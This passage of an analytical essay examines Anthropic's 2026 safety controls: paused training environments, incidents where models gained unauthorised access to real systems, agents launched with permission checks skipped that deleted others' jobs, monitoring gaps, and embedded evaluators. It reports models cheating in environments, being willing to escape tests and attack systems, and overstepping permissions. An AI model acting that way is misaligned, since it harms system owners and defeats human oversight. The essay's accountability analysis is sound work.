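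| Pause higher-risk training environments for several weeks | The same incidents | Yes |

A training environment is a set of tasks on which a model learns through trial and reward. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using and reinstated those only after repairing them. Reassigning engineers also meant that product teams stopped developing most new features. The freeze and the reassignment are better evidence that safety concerns changed decisions than the later pauses, which came when the company was already under public scrutiny. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason for some of this work, because security protects its own technology from theft.

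In its August post, Anthropic credits its security team with directing the April security effort but does not identify an officer or committee behind any of the five decisions. It also does not mention the Responsible Scaling Officer or the Trust. A decision record would show whether the officer ordered any of the pauses or only learned of them later, which readers need to know to judge whether the role works.

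OpenAI also paused some training in 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release. Those decisions show that the company could stop, but judging its committees also requires knowing whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pauses and whether the chief executive or the board made the final decision.

Anthropic set clearer conditions for restarting work than for stopping it. Each team that moved to security in April had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work. Cyber evaluations resumed after engineers added software that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. By the end of August most of the paused training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review.

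Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. It has since been tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. The company could test those rules by adding environments with known faults, just as the retailer's auditors could use invented permission requests.

An experiment supports Anthropic's decision to pause the riskier environments. Researchers trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. In simulations, this model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, did not misbehave to the same degree. The result makes it plausible that bad environments contributed to the July incidents. However, the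 researchers chose environments with known faults, and Anthropic thinks cheating was not the only cause.

### What Anthropic's controls missed

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company's test environment had internet access by mistake, and nobody corrected the instructions telling the models they had none. In one case a fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic accepts that the models also behaved badly, because they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

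The spring security work had overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside companies. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but it generally checked only a sample of records afterwards. A personal blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that all three incidents occurred in a type of use that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. If each incident produced one record and the sample was random, the chance of finding any of them would be about 0.6%.

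According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest of these three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its failure. Casar saw nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair inference from the dates, although a later routine check might still have found them. The fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed for even longer.

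Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026) describes another case, found by an outside organisation. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed unauthorised actions by agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models. This time the testers had deliberately given Anthropic's model internet access.

Anthropic's August risk report describes a failure much closer to the retailer's problems. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Neither logging nor automated monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with a setting that skipped permission checks. These agents deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident, and staff noticed and shut the agents down.

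The company discovered the problem because the agents broke something people were using. If the agents had only copied files, discovery might have taken much longer. Several of the controls described earlier would have helped: separate identities for the new agents, permissions they could not bypass, and a review of instructions left over from older work. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive computers.

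A wrong label caused a much larger gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the failure lasted eleven months. According to thezvi's discussion, about 50,000 people took part, and their traffic was labeled as internal use. Somebody may have had a sensible reason for exempting staff from the filters, but the exemption then applied to a large group of outsiders. If the exemption had carried a date and a named owner, someone would have had to review it.

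Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. It rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage very low in February and the corresponding risk low in August. Neither rating is a measured probability, so readers can't tell how much the risk has increased, but the change shows the company was willing to publish a less favourable judgement of itself.

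### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work within the company. These "embedded" evaluators would have deeper access to models and internal information than outside testers usually get. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

On 19 October, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 December in its Frontier Safety Roadmap to publish a proposal on how governments could support such evaluators. The proposal is to cover who would fund them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Anthropic expects to use its own experience of working with evaluators, but the roadmap does not name one or give a starting date. A separate proposal on controlling the pace of AI development is due on 15 January 2027, though Anthropic may instead publish its reasons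 for deciding against one.

An earlier visit suggests what evaluators could contribute. According to the personal blog post, a staff member at METR, which later helped investigate OpenAI's agents, spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring. The visitor found several new weaknesses, and the company has fixed some of them. Someone with that kind of access might also have noticed the employee whose agents nobody was monitoring, which testing the released model would not have revealed.

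Evaluators who stay for a year would understand the company better than a visitor, but they would also make friends there and might hope for a job. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports would be a good start against such conflicts of interest. Those reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and they should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for income.

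If the evaluators can only observe, they can report a misconfigured test but must wait for an employee to stop it. Letting them halt any test would be faster, but they might sometimes stop useful safety work because they misunderstood it. A reasonable compromise is to let them pause a test for an hour while someone with authority investigates. They should also be free to publish their disagreements with the company, after removing details that would help an attacker.

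### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders can compare versions of Anthropic's policy and see whether a promise has disappeared or the Trust has gained a power. It is much harder for them to check how often anyone uses the powers it describes.

Admissions of failure are fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent 133 million unfiltered conversations, but they don't rule out other failures. The favourable view that thezvi takes of the August report depends on Anthropic not having left out something worse. He points to signs that the public version omits at least one matter entirely. Anthropic may have a good reason, since describing a weakness can help people exploit it, but readers have to take the company's word for how serious the omitted matter is.

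Reassuring claims need more caution. Anthropic reports that its automated system for attacking its own biological safeguards beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. Anthropic designed the system, ran the comparison and judged that it had met its own goal. But in the August report, thezvi was struck by how much better the UK's AI Security Institute seemed than Anthropic's other methods at finding new ways around the safeguards. The automated system may have improved on those methods, and the institute could test this by competing against it.

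The number of published incidents is a poor way to compare developers, because a company that searches thoroughly and reports everything will look worse than one that does neither. A fairer comparison would be based on how each incident came to light, how long it had gone unnoticed and whether outsiders could examine the records. Anthropic does poorly on the first two measures for the July incidents. It planned an independent review with METR, which could improve its result on the third if METR can see the records and publish its findings.

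Rosenbacke and colleagues' four tests show what is missing from the official documents. If the retailer asked its supplier who can stop an agent that runs inside the company, Anthropic's policy would provide a job title and the date the current rules took effect, but not the officer's name, a measured stopping time or the result of an observed drill. The pauses in 2026 show that Anthropic can stop large amounts of work over days or weeks, but not how quickly it could stop one dangerous agent at night. The retailer could ask for that stopping time, and the name of whoever timed the drill, when its contract comes up for renewal.
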